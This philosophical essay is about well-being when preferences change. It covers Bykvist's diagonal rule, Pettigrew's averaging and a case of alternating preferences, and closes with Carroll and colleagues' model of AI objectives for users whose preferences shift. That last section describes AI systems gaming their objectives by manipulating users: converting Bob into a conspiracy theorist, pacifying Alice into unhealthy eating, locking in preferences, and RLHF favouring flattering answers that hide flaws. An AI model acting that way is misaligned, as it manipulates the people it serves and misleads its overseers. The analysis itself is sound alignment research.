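The problem also arises for some philosophers who think a good life takes more than getting what one wants. They hold that a life must also be objectively worthwhile, and use preferences only to break ties between equally worthwhile lives. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, these philosophers still have to decide which of a person's possible preferences should break the tie.

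### A grid of possible lives

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* sets out such cases in a grid. It looks like the one for Nagel's adventurous youth, but its rows and columns stand for whole lives you might lead instead of periods in one life. Each row gives the attitudes you would have while leading one of the lives. Each column gives the life you would have those attitudes about. The marriage case could look like this:

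| | About being married | About being single |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

A positive number means that you favour a life, a negative number that you disfavour it, and zero that you are indifferent to it. If you married, you would disfavour married life and be indifferent to single life. If you stayed single, you would favour single life, but you would favour married life even more.

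The signs matter because a preference between two things doesn't show whether either is good for you. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having one. If satisfying that preference were a positive good, you could improve your life just by acquiring more preferences like it.

Bykvist also simplifies the model by assuming that all the lives are equally long, and that each number stands for an attitude to a life as a whole, which you hold with the same strength throughout that life. He assumes too that the attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic, so that nobody can dismiss a row as the product of confusion or manipulation.

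### Two principles that can't both be true

One might hope to settle these cases by working from principles that anyone who cares about preferences would accept. Bykvist considers two.

- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it.
- **Dominance:** if you would prefer one life to another whichever of the two you led, it is better for you than the other.

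Dominance seems especially safe, because it applies only when your possible selves agree. But now swap the two numbers in the first row of the marriage grid:

| | About being married | About being single |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | 0 | −2 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

The two principles contradict each other here:

1. Marriage would not be good for you, because you would feel neutral about it while married.
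2. Single life would be good for you, because you would favour it while single.
3. A life that isn't good for you can't be better for you than one that is, so marriage is not better for you than single life.
4. But you would prefer marriage if you were married (0 against −2) and also if you were single (8 against 6), so by Dominance marriage is better for you.

The argument uses only the signs of the numbers and the order of the two numbers within each row, so it doesn't depend on comparing how strongly your married and single selves feel. Someone who thinks such comparisons are impossible, and hopes to use only rankings, therefore faces the contradiction too.

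### Ways out that Bykvist rejects

Better information can resolve disagreements between your possible selves over wishes you want fulfilled only if you still have them, but not over ideals. What you would want with full information still depends on your character, which the choice may change. Defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively worthwhile would guarantee agreement, but the desires would then add nothing to the judgment of what is worthwhile. They couldn't break ties either, since an ideal self would be indifferent between equally worthwhile lives.

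Another option is to give up on finding one answer and say that single life is better relative to the attitudes you would have if married, and that marriage is better relative to the attitudes you would have if single. These claims are consistent, but for someone who wants to know whether to marry, they only restate the problem. Bykvist regards this option as a last resort.

A more practical suggestion is to go by the attitudes you will actually have. In the career case, this makes Oxford better for you if you go to Oxford and Sweden better if you go to Sweden. But then you would have to know which career you will choose before you could work out which one to choose, and by that point you would have nothing left to deliberate about. Hare and Hedden examine theories with a related feature, on which what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do. A weaker version of the suggestion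 requires only that you choose a life that would still be at least as good as the alternatives once you had chosen it. Both careers pass that test. In the original marriage case neither option does, though it seems there should be something prudent to do.

You could instead judge every life you might have led by your actual attitudes. If you went to Oxford and now find fiddling tedious, the Swedish life would have been a poor one for you, even though you would have loved it. This approach loses much of the appeal of a theory based on preferences, which was supposed to adapt to the kind of person you become. It also can't compare the possible lives of a child who is never conceived, because that child has no actual attitudes.

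Comparing lives only with each other can miss whether you would love or detest the life you lead. Suppose you would rate lives A and B both at −20 if you led A, and both at 20 if you led B. You would be indifferent between them either way, so someone who looks only at comparisons should call them equally good. Yet you would detest A while living it, and you would love B. This is a problem for keeping Dominance while dropping the claim that lives are good or bad in themselves, which economists might prefer to do because they are often suspicious of absolute attitudes.

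Dominance can also produce a circle. Suppose that you could lead any of three lives, and that your ranking would depend on which one you led:

| Life you lead | Your ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

Each ranking is consistent. But you would prefer A to B in both life A and life B, so A is better for you than B. In the same way, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The rankings form the same pattern as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where a minority objected to each result. Here the circle arises even though the two selves who would lead the lives being compared agree every time.

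Adding up each column of the grid would avoid both the contradiction and the circle, since every life would get one total. But whose attitudes should go into the total? If every logically possible attitude counts, there is an equally strong opposite attitude to cancel each one. If only the attitudes from available lives count, a third option can reverse the order of the other two:

| | About life A | About life B |
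|---|---|---|
| If you lead A | 0 | 20 |
| If you lead B | 0 | 20 |
| If you lead C | 50 | 5 |

Without C, life B wins by 40 to 0. With C available, A wins by 50 to 45, although you would feel nothing for A while leading it and would love B. The opinions you would have had in C seem irrelevant if you are going to lead A or B. Column totals also give the wrong result for the two lives you would rate at −20 or 20, because each column adds up to zero.

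### Judging each life by the person who would lead it

Bykvist's own rule uses only the numbers on the diagonal of the grid. If $u_{A,B}$ is your attitude, while leading life $A$, towards life $B$, then

$$A \text{ is better for you than } B \iff u_{A,A} > u_{B,B}$$

In the original marriage case, you would rate marriage at −2 while married and single life at 6 while single. You should therefore stay single, even though you will then wish you had married. The answer is the same whether you marry or stay single, so you can use it to decide.

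The rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and rejects Dominance. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, concludes that a life can be better for you even if you wouldn't rank it higher while leading it. An example from Pettigrew makes this odd-sounding claim seem quite ordinary. A cafeteria offers two set menus. The first is a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, followed by lemon sorbet. The second is a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet, and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, followed by the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream. But you should obviously choose the sorbet menu, because you will love the sorbet.

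It is easy to compare a life you would favour with one you would dislike, but comparing two lives you would favour requires a common zero and a common unit, as in Aneri's case. Bykvist's signs suggest putting the zero at whatever each self is indifferent to. Adding 3 to all of the police officer's utilities would then no longer be harmless relabelling, because it would represent her as liking things she is indifferent to. The unit remains a problem, though Bykvist thinks comparisons of strength are commonplace, as when people say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also thinks that economists who compare the sizes of preferences between selves are in no better position than he is.

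He also suggests that one could define indifference to something as having no preference between it and its absence. This definition works for headaches but is awkward for whole lives, because not leading a particular life usually means leading another, and how you feel about that depends on which other life it is.

The rule resembles Bricker's theory, as Bykvist notes, and it raises the same worry about pills that make people content with anything. Bykvist can exclude that contentment as inauthentic. But Aneri would come to love police work gradually, as people acquire many of their values. She might rate policing at 7 as a police officer and conservation at 6 as a conservation officer. If her love of police work counts as authentic, the rule then favours policing, and Pettigrew's complaint about changing one's values for a very slightly better fit applies too.

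### McKerlie on regret

In the marriage case, someone who stays single will spend their life wishing they had married. McKerlie's *Comments on Krister Bykvist ‘Prudence for Changing Selves’* (2007) suggests that this might matter more than Bykvist allowed. McKerlie accepts the broad idea that prudence requires creating whichever future self would be better off, but disagrees with Bykvist about what makes a self better off, and in particular about whether preferences between lives count in addition to how much one likes the life one has.

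McKerlie's example is someone who is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets never having written a book that did justice to their best ideas. Bykvist turns the suggestion into a simple formula, which starts with your attitude to your own life and subtracts the amount by which you would have preferred your favourite alternative:

$$V(A) = u_{A,A} - \left(\max_X u_{A,X} - u_{A,A}\right)$$

The formula seems attractive when the diagonal gives a tie:

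| | About life A | About life B |
|---|---|---|
| If you lead A | 5 | 2 |
| If you lead B | 10 | 5 |

You would like each life equally while leading it, but in B you would wish you were leading A. The formula gives A a value of 5 and B a value of 5 − 5 = 0.

Bykvist objects that regret at missing a third life can distort the comparison between two others. Suppose that whether you led A or B, you would feel neutral about A and rate B at 20. Suppose also that you would rate a blissful life C, which need not be one that anyone could have given you, at 100 if you led B, but not if you led A. The formula then gives A a value of 0 − 20 = −20 and B a value of 20 − 80 = −60. So B counts as bad for you, and worse than A, although you would love leading B.

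He also argues that a separate term for regret is redundant. The numbers in the grid stand for attitudes to whole lives, and the disappointed writer's life includes the regret. The number for that life therefore already reflects how the writer feels about having that career *while regretting the book*, so subtracting something for regret would count it twice.

This reply is convincing for regret that people feel. McKerlie could fall back on the claim that a frustrated preference is bad even if it causes no unpleasant feelings. But then someone who leads their favourite life could still be badly off in many respects, because they prefer their second choice to their third and their third to their fourth, and they get none of these. We could instead count only preferences for lives better than the one they have. But if missing those lives causes no regret, Bykvist doesn't see how this makes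 things worse, because he thinks the absence of a good is not itself an evil. Counting every life that a person favours but doesn't lead would be stranger still, because being able to be happy in many different lives would make people worse off.

Moreno's objection to the diagonal rule for *periods* of a life is harder to answer in this way. In Nagel's case, both the adventurous youth and the quiet old age happen, so a young self who objects to the quiet years is objecting to something that will actually happen. With two alternative lives, only one happens. One can therefore accept Bykvist's rule for choosing between lives and still think that Vera's past wish about her later years counts.

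### Cheragh's novel

The grid has no row for the person making the decision. Bykvist assumes that you have the same attitudes throughout each life, so your married and single selves never shared a past. But if you are wondering whether to marry, you already have views about it, and you will have held them for a time whatever you do. Pettigrew's averaging method also includes the preferences of this present self.

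He applies it to Cheragh, who for five years has had a great novel in her imagination. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the novel won't meet them, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, she will know that the novel would have met them, and she will wish she had written it. Her decision is self-frustrating, like the one about marriage. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

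| | About writing it | About not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheragh now | 8 | 3 |
| Later, if she writes it | 2 | 4 |
| Later, if she doesn't | 8 | 3 |

If her present and later selves have equal weight, writing scores (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and not writing scores (3 + 3)/2 = 3, so she should write the novel. The diagonal rule, applied only to her later selves, compares 2 with 3 and favours not writing. The two methods disagree only because the first counts her present enthusiasm.

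The two methods treat regret in the same way. Pettigrew's formula uses only the utility that each self assigns to the life the person actually leads. It leaves out the 4 that the published Cheragh gives to not having written and the 8 that the unpublished Cheragh gives to having written. Pettigrew therefore thinks self-frustrating choices pose no special problem. He accepts that it would be paradoxical for a rule to recommend an option that you would then think you *should not* have chosen. But Cheragh can wish the novel didn't exist and still think she was right to write it, given what she wanted at the time.

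The weights can matter more here than they did for Vera, because Pettigrew allows a self's weight to depend on how much it has in common with the present self, and Cheragh's choice about writing the novel determines how much that will be. Suppose her later self would despise the book and rate it at −4. With equal weights, writing scores 2 and not writing scores 3, so she shouldn't write it. But if her change of standards reduces the later self's weight to a third of the total, writing scores (2 × 8 − 4)/3 = 4 and not writing still scores 3, so she should. The more the book would alienate her from her present self, the less her later contempt for it may count, which favours the self who is deciding over the one who will live with the result.

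### "I'll be glad I did it"

In self-reinforcing cases, the temptation is instead to treat later approval as a justification. Pettigrew's Deborah has decided to have a baby and can try to become pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child she conceives while carrying it will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits, the child will not face this risk. At present she strongly prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the resulting child so much that she will be glad she had that child rather than the one she would have had later.

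Deborah might argue that she will be glad she conceived now, so she may as well do it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who discussed a similar case, wanted to explain why this is bad reasoning when the same argument seems to be a good one for going for a run. Deborah's gladness can't show that she *must* conceive now, because she would be equally glad if she waited. At most, it could show that she is permitted to conceive now.

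Pettigrew thinks the argument doesn't show even that, partly because it ignores what Deborah wants now. He assumes that she would value her situation equally highly whichever child she had, so her later preferences don't favour either option and her present preference decides between them. Suppose she will rate either outcome at 9, but now rates waiting at 7 and conceiving at once at 1. If her present and later ratings get equal weight, waiting averages 8 and conceiving at once averages 5.

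His other reason is that the argument makes the wrong comparison. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak book and a frothy one, and you currently have no preference. You will get so caught up in whichever you read that you will be glad you didn't read the other. But the bleak book will depress you, so you will give even that one a low value, while the frothy one will lift your spirits and you will value it highly. You should choose the frothy book, although you would be glad to have read either. The right comparison, which is Bykvist's diagonal again, is between how you would feel about the bleak book after reading it and how you would feel about the frothy book after reading that one.

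Unlike Harman, Pettigrew concludes that the reasoning is bad in the case of the run too. The runner would have to add that he doesn't now prefer to stay in and watch a film, or at least that the later benefit outweighs that preference. He would also have to add that he will value the run more after running than he would value the film after watching it.

The verdict about Deborah is surely right, but averaging supports it only for some ratings. If the illness would make her bond with her child so intense that she would later rate having conceived at once at 16, that option would score (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 and beat waiting. She could avoid this by giving her present self more weight, but it seems wrong for the answer to depend on that. The likelihood that her child will develop cancer at forty is a reason to wait, however much she would come to love that child.

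### Attitudes that change within a life

The grid gives a marriage one number, but people's feelings about a marriage change while they are in it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* acknowledges that the model leaves out conflicts over time. It adds that a life can be good even if the person doesn't favour it at every moment, as long as the times when they do make up for the times when they don't.

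Whether the later good years make up for the earlier bad ones depends on how one combines the ratings from different times. Suppose that if you married, you would rate your marriage at −2 for ten years and then at 5 for twenty, and that if you stayed single, you would rate single life at 2 for all thirty years. The marriage averages 1.5 if each phase counts equally, which favors staying single, but about 2.7 if each year counts equally, which favors marrying. The diagonal rule compares the marriage as you would rate it if married with single life as you would rate it if single, but it doesn't settle which average to use.

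The rule doesn't help Vera. She will have the same attitudes whether she keeps or sells, so the two rows of her grid are identical, and comparing the cells on the diagonal just means comparing how she feels about keeping with how she feels about selling. Those feelings differ from one time to another, so to put a single number in each cell, she would already need a way to combine her preferences from different times.

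## Preferences that keep reversing

Vera's feelings about the house reverse twice and then stay the same for fifteen years. Some people's preferences never settle. Someone might want company every winter and solitude every summer, or leave a church and return to it four times in ten years.

Preferences that keep reversing are hard for aggregation rules to handle, because the usual reasons for siding with one self depend on where it comes in a sequence. Deferring to a later self can make sense when it has revised what an earlier one thought. But when a person goes back and forth, the fact that a view came later is no evidence that it is better, because she will soon change her mind again and return to a view she has already abandoned several times.

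When two preferences alternate regularly, it is also hard to say which is the normal one, because each interrupts the other. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a contrasting example of temptation. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. By 1.31 he will again think five would have been best. The wish for thirty minutes interrupts a preference he holds both before and after it. Pettigrew observes that we tend to side with the one o'clock preference in such cases, perhaps because the change is brief and lasts only while the person is in a particular situation.

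### A year between the city and the country

Suppose Nadia prefers the city in odd-numbered months and the country in even-numbered ones. Her satisfaction is 3 in an odd month spent in the city, 2 in an even month spent in the country, and 0 in any other month. She starts January in the city.

If she stays there for all 12 months, she gets 6 × 3 = 18. A whole year in the country would give 6 × 2 = 12. If she moves every month, she is always where she wants to be and gets 18 + 12 = 30, minus the cost of 11 moves. If each move costs $c$, moving every month is better than staying in the city when

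$$30 - 11c > 18, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c < \tfrac{12}{11} \approx 1.09$$

She could also stay in the city until the end of November and then move once, which gives 20 − $c$. That is better than moving every month if $c$ is more than 1, and better than never moving if $c$ is less than 2. But the plan does this well only because the calculation stops in December and leaves out the move back. If her preferences keep alternating indefinitely, each month in the country adds 2 and requires two moves, so it is worthwhile only if $c$ is less than 1.

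Now suppose she has to choose one place for the whole year. The length of the year then matters more than it should.

| Rule | 12 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the last self | Country | City |
| One vote for each month | Tie, 6 to 6 | City, 6 to 5 |
| Add up satisfaction | City, 18 to 12 | City, 18 to 10 |

Following Nadia's last self is arbitrary because shortening the year by a month would reverse her final preference without changing anything else about her. Following her present self is also arbitrary, since she would choose the city if she decided on 31 January and the country a day later. Adding up her satisfaction gives a steadier answer, but only if the scores of 3 and 2 are on the same scale.

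### Noise, cycles and changes of conviction

These sums treat each of Nadia's preferences as being about the month in which she has it. Whether that is right depends on why her preferences keep reversing.

Some reversals are random. A person who is almost indifferent between two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Her answers are then best understood as unreliable evidence of a single steady preference, so there are no conflicting selves to reconcile. Averaging many answers would give a better estimate of that preference, although a wrong estimate would matter little to her if she is nearly indifferent.

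Other reversals follow changes in a state, such as mood, season or hunger. Perhaps Nadia's job brings her colleagues to the city every other month, and she wants to be there when they are. Her preferences are then now-for-now, and she can agree in January that she should be in the country in February. Similarly, Pettigrew wants a different dessert on Monday than on Friday, but agrees on both days about which to have when. Nadia's selves disagree only about whether the moves are worth paying for.

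A change of conviction creates a more serious conflict. Suppose that in odd months Nadia believes city life is right for her all year round, and values every month in the city at 3, including the even ones. In even months she believes the same about the country, and values every month there at 2. A year in the city is then worth 36 to each odd-month self and nothing to each even-month self, for an average of 18. A year in the country averages 12. Moving every month gives her six city months, worth 18 to each odd-month self, and six country months, worth 12 to each even-month self, for an average of 15. She should therefore stay in the city even if moving is free. When her preferences were now-for-now, free moves made moving every month by far the best plan.

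A change of mood can also change a person's convictions. Someone who is exhausted may conclude that her work is worthless and always has been. If she reaches that conclusion only when she hasn't slept, she has a reason to discount it. It is less obvious what to do when someone finds ambition admirable in spring and absurd in autumn, because neither season seems a better time to judge.

### How often people's choices fluctuate

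People's choices often change even over short periods. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between lotteries and repeated some of the questions. When other questions separated the repetitions, 90 per cent of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. Almost all of these changes were on what the researchers call "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better.

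The experiment tested three explanations. People's preferences might change with their mood or circumstances. They might have stable preferences but make mistakes in working out which option they prefer. Or they might vary their answers on purpose. To distinguish between these, Agranov and Ortoleva also asked some questions three times in a row, after telling participants that they would. Moods should hardly change between one question and an immediate repetition, and people who know that the question is the same have no need to work out the answer again. Yet 71 per cent of participants gave different answers. Of these, 79 per cent said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, and they typically explained that they were hedging or diversifying. When participants could pay a small fee for a coin flip, 29 per cent of all participants did so at least once.

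Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate variation is the main cause, though they note that their data can't rule out preferences that shift even between consecutive questions. In smaller follow-up experiments, half the participants varied their answers when the stakes were ten times higher, 34 per cent did so when choosing between earlier and later payments, and 42 per cent did so when dividing money between people. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) charged participants a small amount to make a definite choice but let them have a computer choose at random for free. Most participants chose the random option at least some of the time.

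Other studies have repeated questions mainly to check how reliable the answers were. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants made the same choice again 70.8 per cent of the time, and in *Ambiguity preferences for health* they did so 76 per cent of the time. Both studies repeated questions on which people were close to indifferent, so these figures probably exaggerate how often choices change in general. But simple tastes vary too. In *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing*, people saw ten pairs of colours four times each and picked the same colour every time in only about seven of the pairs. Consistency was lowest on a more consequential subject. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants choosing between forms of depression treatment and maternity care made the same choice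 again 57.9 per cent of the time.

These results concern repetitions within a single session or survey, so they are weak evidence about preferences that alternate over months. There is some evidence about preferences that change with a temporary state such as hunger. In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for a set time the following week. Workers chose unhealthy snacks more often if they expected to be hungry at that time, but also if they were hungry when they chose. The usual explanation for the effect of present hunger is that people wrongly expect it to last. They might instead know that they will feel differently and not care, which would be a real conflict between selves. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is correct.

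This research suggests that someone may give two different answers because she is unsure or wants a bit of each option, not because her preference has changed. None of it shows how often people change a conviction and later change it back.

### Paying for every swap

A person who acts on each present preference can lose a lot by switching. Suppose each of Nadia's moves reduces her total by 1.9 and her preferences are now-for-now. If she considers only the current month, she will move every month, because being in the right place is always worth at least 2. After 11 moves she has 30 − 20.9 = 9.1, about half of what she would have had by staying in the city. But she got something from each move, because she always lived where she wanted to.

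People whose preferences keep reversing can pay repeatedly and gain nothing. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals on the same evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning Pettigrew prefers *Hamilton*, so he pays a little for that ticket instead of taking the other for free. In the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays again to swap, which leaves him with the ticket he could have had for free.

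If Nadia's preferences are convictions, she could pay to reverse the same choice every month for a year. Suppose she has to book a home for the following year, and the agency has provisionally given her a house in the country. It charges 1 for each change. In January she switches to a flat in the city, in February she switches back, and she continues like this each month. By the end of December she has paid 12 times and has the country house she started with.

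Arif Ahmed's objection to caring less about distant selves assumes that anyone open to this kind of exploitation is irrational. Pettigrew points out that, on this assumption, far more than unusual patterns of discounting would be irrational. Anyone who switches from preferring one outcome to preferring another, for any reason, is open to exploitation, so even a single change of mind would count as irrational.

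It would also condemn many people who use Pettigrew's averaging method. If they always give extra weight to their current self, their decisions will change as that self changes. A few days into her police training, for example, Aneri might prefer a future with some independence at work. Once the job has changed her values, she might prefer one with less. Fixing the weights for life would prevent such changes, but Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix them is to make them all equal, and he doesn't think rationality requires equal weights.

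He therefore rejects Ahmed's premise. He has no particular reason to expect a friend to offer him those two tickets at those prices and times. If it happens, he will choose badly, but that doesn't show he should have had different preferences. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved his money in this case. But if the friend had asked him only in the morning, he would have ended up with the ticket his actual morning self liked less. No alternative set of preferences would have served him better in every situation he might have faced.

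Pettigrew compares this with a well-known argument about beliefs. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet. She will pay £9 for a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under five feet, and for £4 she will sell a bet that pays £10 if Andi is under six feet. She is then certain to lose at least £5, and she loses £15 if Andi's height is between the two. Here too, one could reply that she may never meet anyone who offers her both bets. But Pettigrew thinks there is still an argument against her beliefs, because some consistent set of beliefs would earn her more on average across all the bets she might face, however tall Andi is. That argument works because she values the winnings in the same way throughout. When preferences change, there is no single set of values for judging how well the person did overall,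 since the morning self and the afternoon self would judge the same evening differently.

This is a good defence of people who change their minds occasionally, but parts of it are weaker for Nadia. She has good reason to expect more chances to swap, and the agency could easily learn her pattern. In both odd and even months, she would rather have the country house for free than after paying 12 fees, so both her selves can see her year of swapping as a mistake. But the mistake was acting on every change of mind, and she could stop doing that without giving up either conviction.

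It would also help Nadia to predict what her later selves will do and take that into account, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*. In January she can predict that her December self will book the country house whatever she does now, so she has no reason to pay for the city flat. This saves her the fees, but it leaves the decision to whichever self comes last before the deadline. If bookings closed in November, she would end up in the city.

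### Taking turns and other remedies

Averaging over a whole cycle is a better way to keep the deadline from determining the result. Over one odd month and one even month, staying in the city averages 1.5 a month and staying in the country averages 1. If the preferences are now-for-now, moving every month averages 2.5 minus the cost of a move. These figures are the same whether the calendar stops in November or December. But changes of conviction rarely come in regular cycles. A woman who believes in God for five years, doubts for eight months and then believes for two years has no obvious period to average over.

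Nadia also needs to keep the weights steady. Suppose she has to choose one place for the whole year and reconsiders every month until she signs a lease, counting all 12 months' preferences each time. With equal weights she always chooses the city. In an even month she would switch to the country only if she gave that month more than four times the weight of any other, so moderately favouring the present doesn't change her choice. Giving more weight to selves with similar values is riskier. If in each month she gives the selves who disagree with her less than two thirds of the weight of those who agree, she will favour the city in odd months and the country in even ones, so averaging won't stop the reversals.

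If Nadia gives her two outlooks equal weight, she is less likely to be alienated from her decisions than someone who uses equal weights to plan fifty years ahead, because she had her other outlook last month and will have it again next month.

Commitment can also stop her from paying for repeated changes. In the social media example, Pettigrew could install an app that logs him off after five minutes. He could also simply adopt a plan and stick to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. But he objects to a general requirement to follow whichever plan looked best when it was adopted. Under that requirement, a person who had once made a plan for her whole life could never rationally act on new preferences, and he doesn't see why the past should bind her so tightly.

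For Nadia the problem is also who makes the commitment. If she signs a lease in January because she wants the city at the time, she has only let her January self win by acting first. In February she would have signed a different lease for an equally good reason. A lease is useful once she has settled on a place by a method that doesn't depend on the month, but it can't replace that method.

Sometimes a third option suits both outlooks fairly well. Suppose Nadia could live in a small town near the city that would give her 1.6 every month. Over the year that makes 19.2, compared with 18 for staying in the city and 19 for moving every month, after subtracting 1 for each move. The town is never her favourite, but it never leaves her with 0. Compromises like this work when a person's outlooks differ over how much of something to have, such as quiet or company. They are less use to someone who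 alternates between thinking that eating meat is wrong and thinking that it is harmless, because eating half as much would still seem wrong to her in some months and pointless in others.

Changing Nadia's preferences would end the problem. If she came to rate the city 3 every month, she would get 36 a year without moving. This gives an adviser or AI assistant that aims for a high total a reason to change her preferences.

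Taking turns doesn't change Nadia's preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did something similar when they varied their answers to get a bit of each lottery. Taking turns is easier to justify when the selves keep coming back. If Nadia accepts the country in February, she can expect a concession in return in March, whereas a young self that makes a sacrifice for an old one never gets anything in return.

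However, the turns have to match the preferences. If Nadia's preferences are now-for-now and she spends January to June in the city and July to December in the country, she gets only 9 + 6 = 15, minus the burden of moving, even though the division looks fair. She would do better to stay in the city all year. Moving every month does match her preferences, but it is worth it only if the burden of moving is small.

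If her preferences are convictions, taking turns averages 15 and staying in the city averages 18, so the argument for taking turns has to be about fairness. Staying in the city gives the even-month selves nothing, although they exist for half the year. If we can't compare the strengths of the two convictions, we have no good reason to favour the city, and taking turns looks more attractive.

Even then, taking turns works only if no self destroys what another did in its turn. If a novelist writes in odd months and deletes her work in even ones, both selves get their turns, but she ends up with no novel. Having a child can't be divided into turns either. Money is easier to divide. Someone who keeps changing her mind about whether to give to charity or save for her family could let each month's self decide what to do with that month's salary, as long as later selves can't take back the donations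 or give away the savings.

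## The rules as objectives for an AI assistant

An assistant that could make Nadia love the city all year round could change her preferences instead of satisfying them, an option she lacks when she signs a lease. The same option exists in more ordinary cases. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant could follow either instruction. It could also have spent those weeks soothing her worries about her health, so that she now eats badly and is perfectly satisfied.

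Alice's case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Micah Carroll and colleagues turn ways of choosing between a person's selves into *objectives*, quantities that an AI system tries to make as large as possible. A person who adopts a bad rule will often notice a repugnant result and make an exception, but a system that optimises an objective makes no exceptions and may find ways of scoring well that nobody intended.

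### A model in which the user can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that depends on the action and on the states before and after it. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward. The function that assigns rewards stays the same throughout, which suits a game with fixed scoring rules better than a person whose preferences change.

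The *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* of Carroll and colleagues lets the function change:

1. At every step the user has a state of mind, $\theta$, which includes whatever affects their judgement of the assistant, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
2. Each state of mind comes with its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which gives a number to every step the assistant might take, including steps at times when the user's state of mind will be different.
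3. An action can change the user's state of mind as well as the outside world.
4. Since two states of mind may rate the same step differently, the designer has to choose whose ratings the assistant should add up.

Treating the user's mind as part of the world and using a single reward function that depends on it would not avoid the choice in the fourth step. Someone would still have to decide whether the reward for a step reflects the preferences the user has before it, after it or at some other time.

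The model cannot directly record a person's wishes about their own preferences. $R_\theta$ rates actions and outside events, so if Nadia wanted to keep her changing tastes, she could express this only by giving low ratings to actions that would alter them.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table matches each with the nearest rule from philosophy. Here $\theta_0$ is the user's state of mind at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end.

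| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | Nearest philosophical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step ($\theta_t$) | Summing now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, as under Hare's requirement |
| Final reward | The user's at the end ($\theta_H$) | Rule by the last self |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start ($\theta_0$) | Rule by the starting self |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had at that step without the assistant | No exact match; it resembles listening only to selves who would exist anyway |
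| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, but the assistant must not alter how their preferences develop | Hare's requirement plus a ban on changing preferences |
| Myopic reward | The user's at that step, looking only one step ahead | The present self's now-for-now preferences alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Rule by a "best" or ideally informed self |
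| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Unanimity, measured against inaction |

The matches are loose. The starting self, for example, is not quite the present self of the Present-aim Theory, because the assistant keeps serving the starting self after that self is gone. Pettigrew's method averages every self's ratings of the whole course of events, and none of the eight does this.

ParetoUD works in two stages. The "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. A policy, meaning a complete plan for what the assistant does in each situation, has this property if every reward function the user could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

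$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\ge\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, judged throughout by $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any other passing policy that does better by one reward function does worse by another. Neither stage compares how strongly different selves hold their preferences.

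Developers can adopt one of these objectives without meaning to. A click on a recommendation reflects the user's state of mind at that moment, so training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge an answer after reading it, which resembles final reward and can favour answers that flatter the raters or conceal flaws in the answers themselves. Learning a user's preferences once and then optimising for them resembles initial reward. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. These comparisons make simplifying assumptions, including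 that the system can identify the state of mind behind each piece of feedback.

### The conspiracy theorist and the reluctant poet

Bob, the man who could become a happy conspiracy theorist, shows how real-time reward can go wrong. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if it shows them, and returns to his original outlook if it does nothing. He rates the two actions as follows.

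| | Show him conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The first dose costs 100, because Bob judges it with his original preferences. The converted Bob judges every later dose and gives it 100. Over $H$ steps, constant exposure therefore scores

$$-100 + 100(H-1)$$

while leaving him alone scores $10H$. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, conversion wins by 100 to 30, and over ten by 800 to 100.

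Final reward favours converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist even when there is only one step, because he approves once converted. Initial reward protects him if the assistant first meets him as he is now. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they first meet, the assistant will keep him one, and will convert him again if he somehow recovers his old outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

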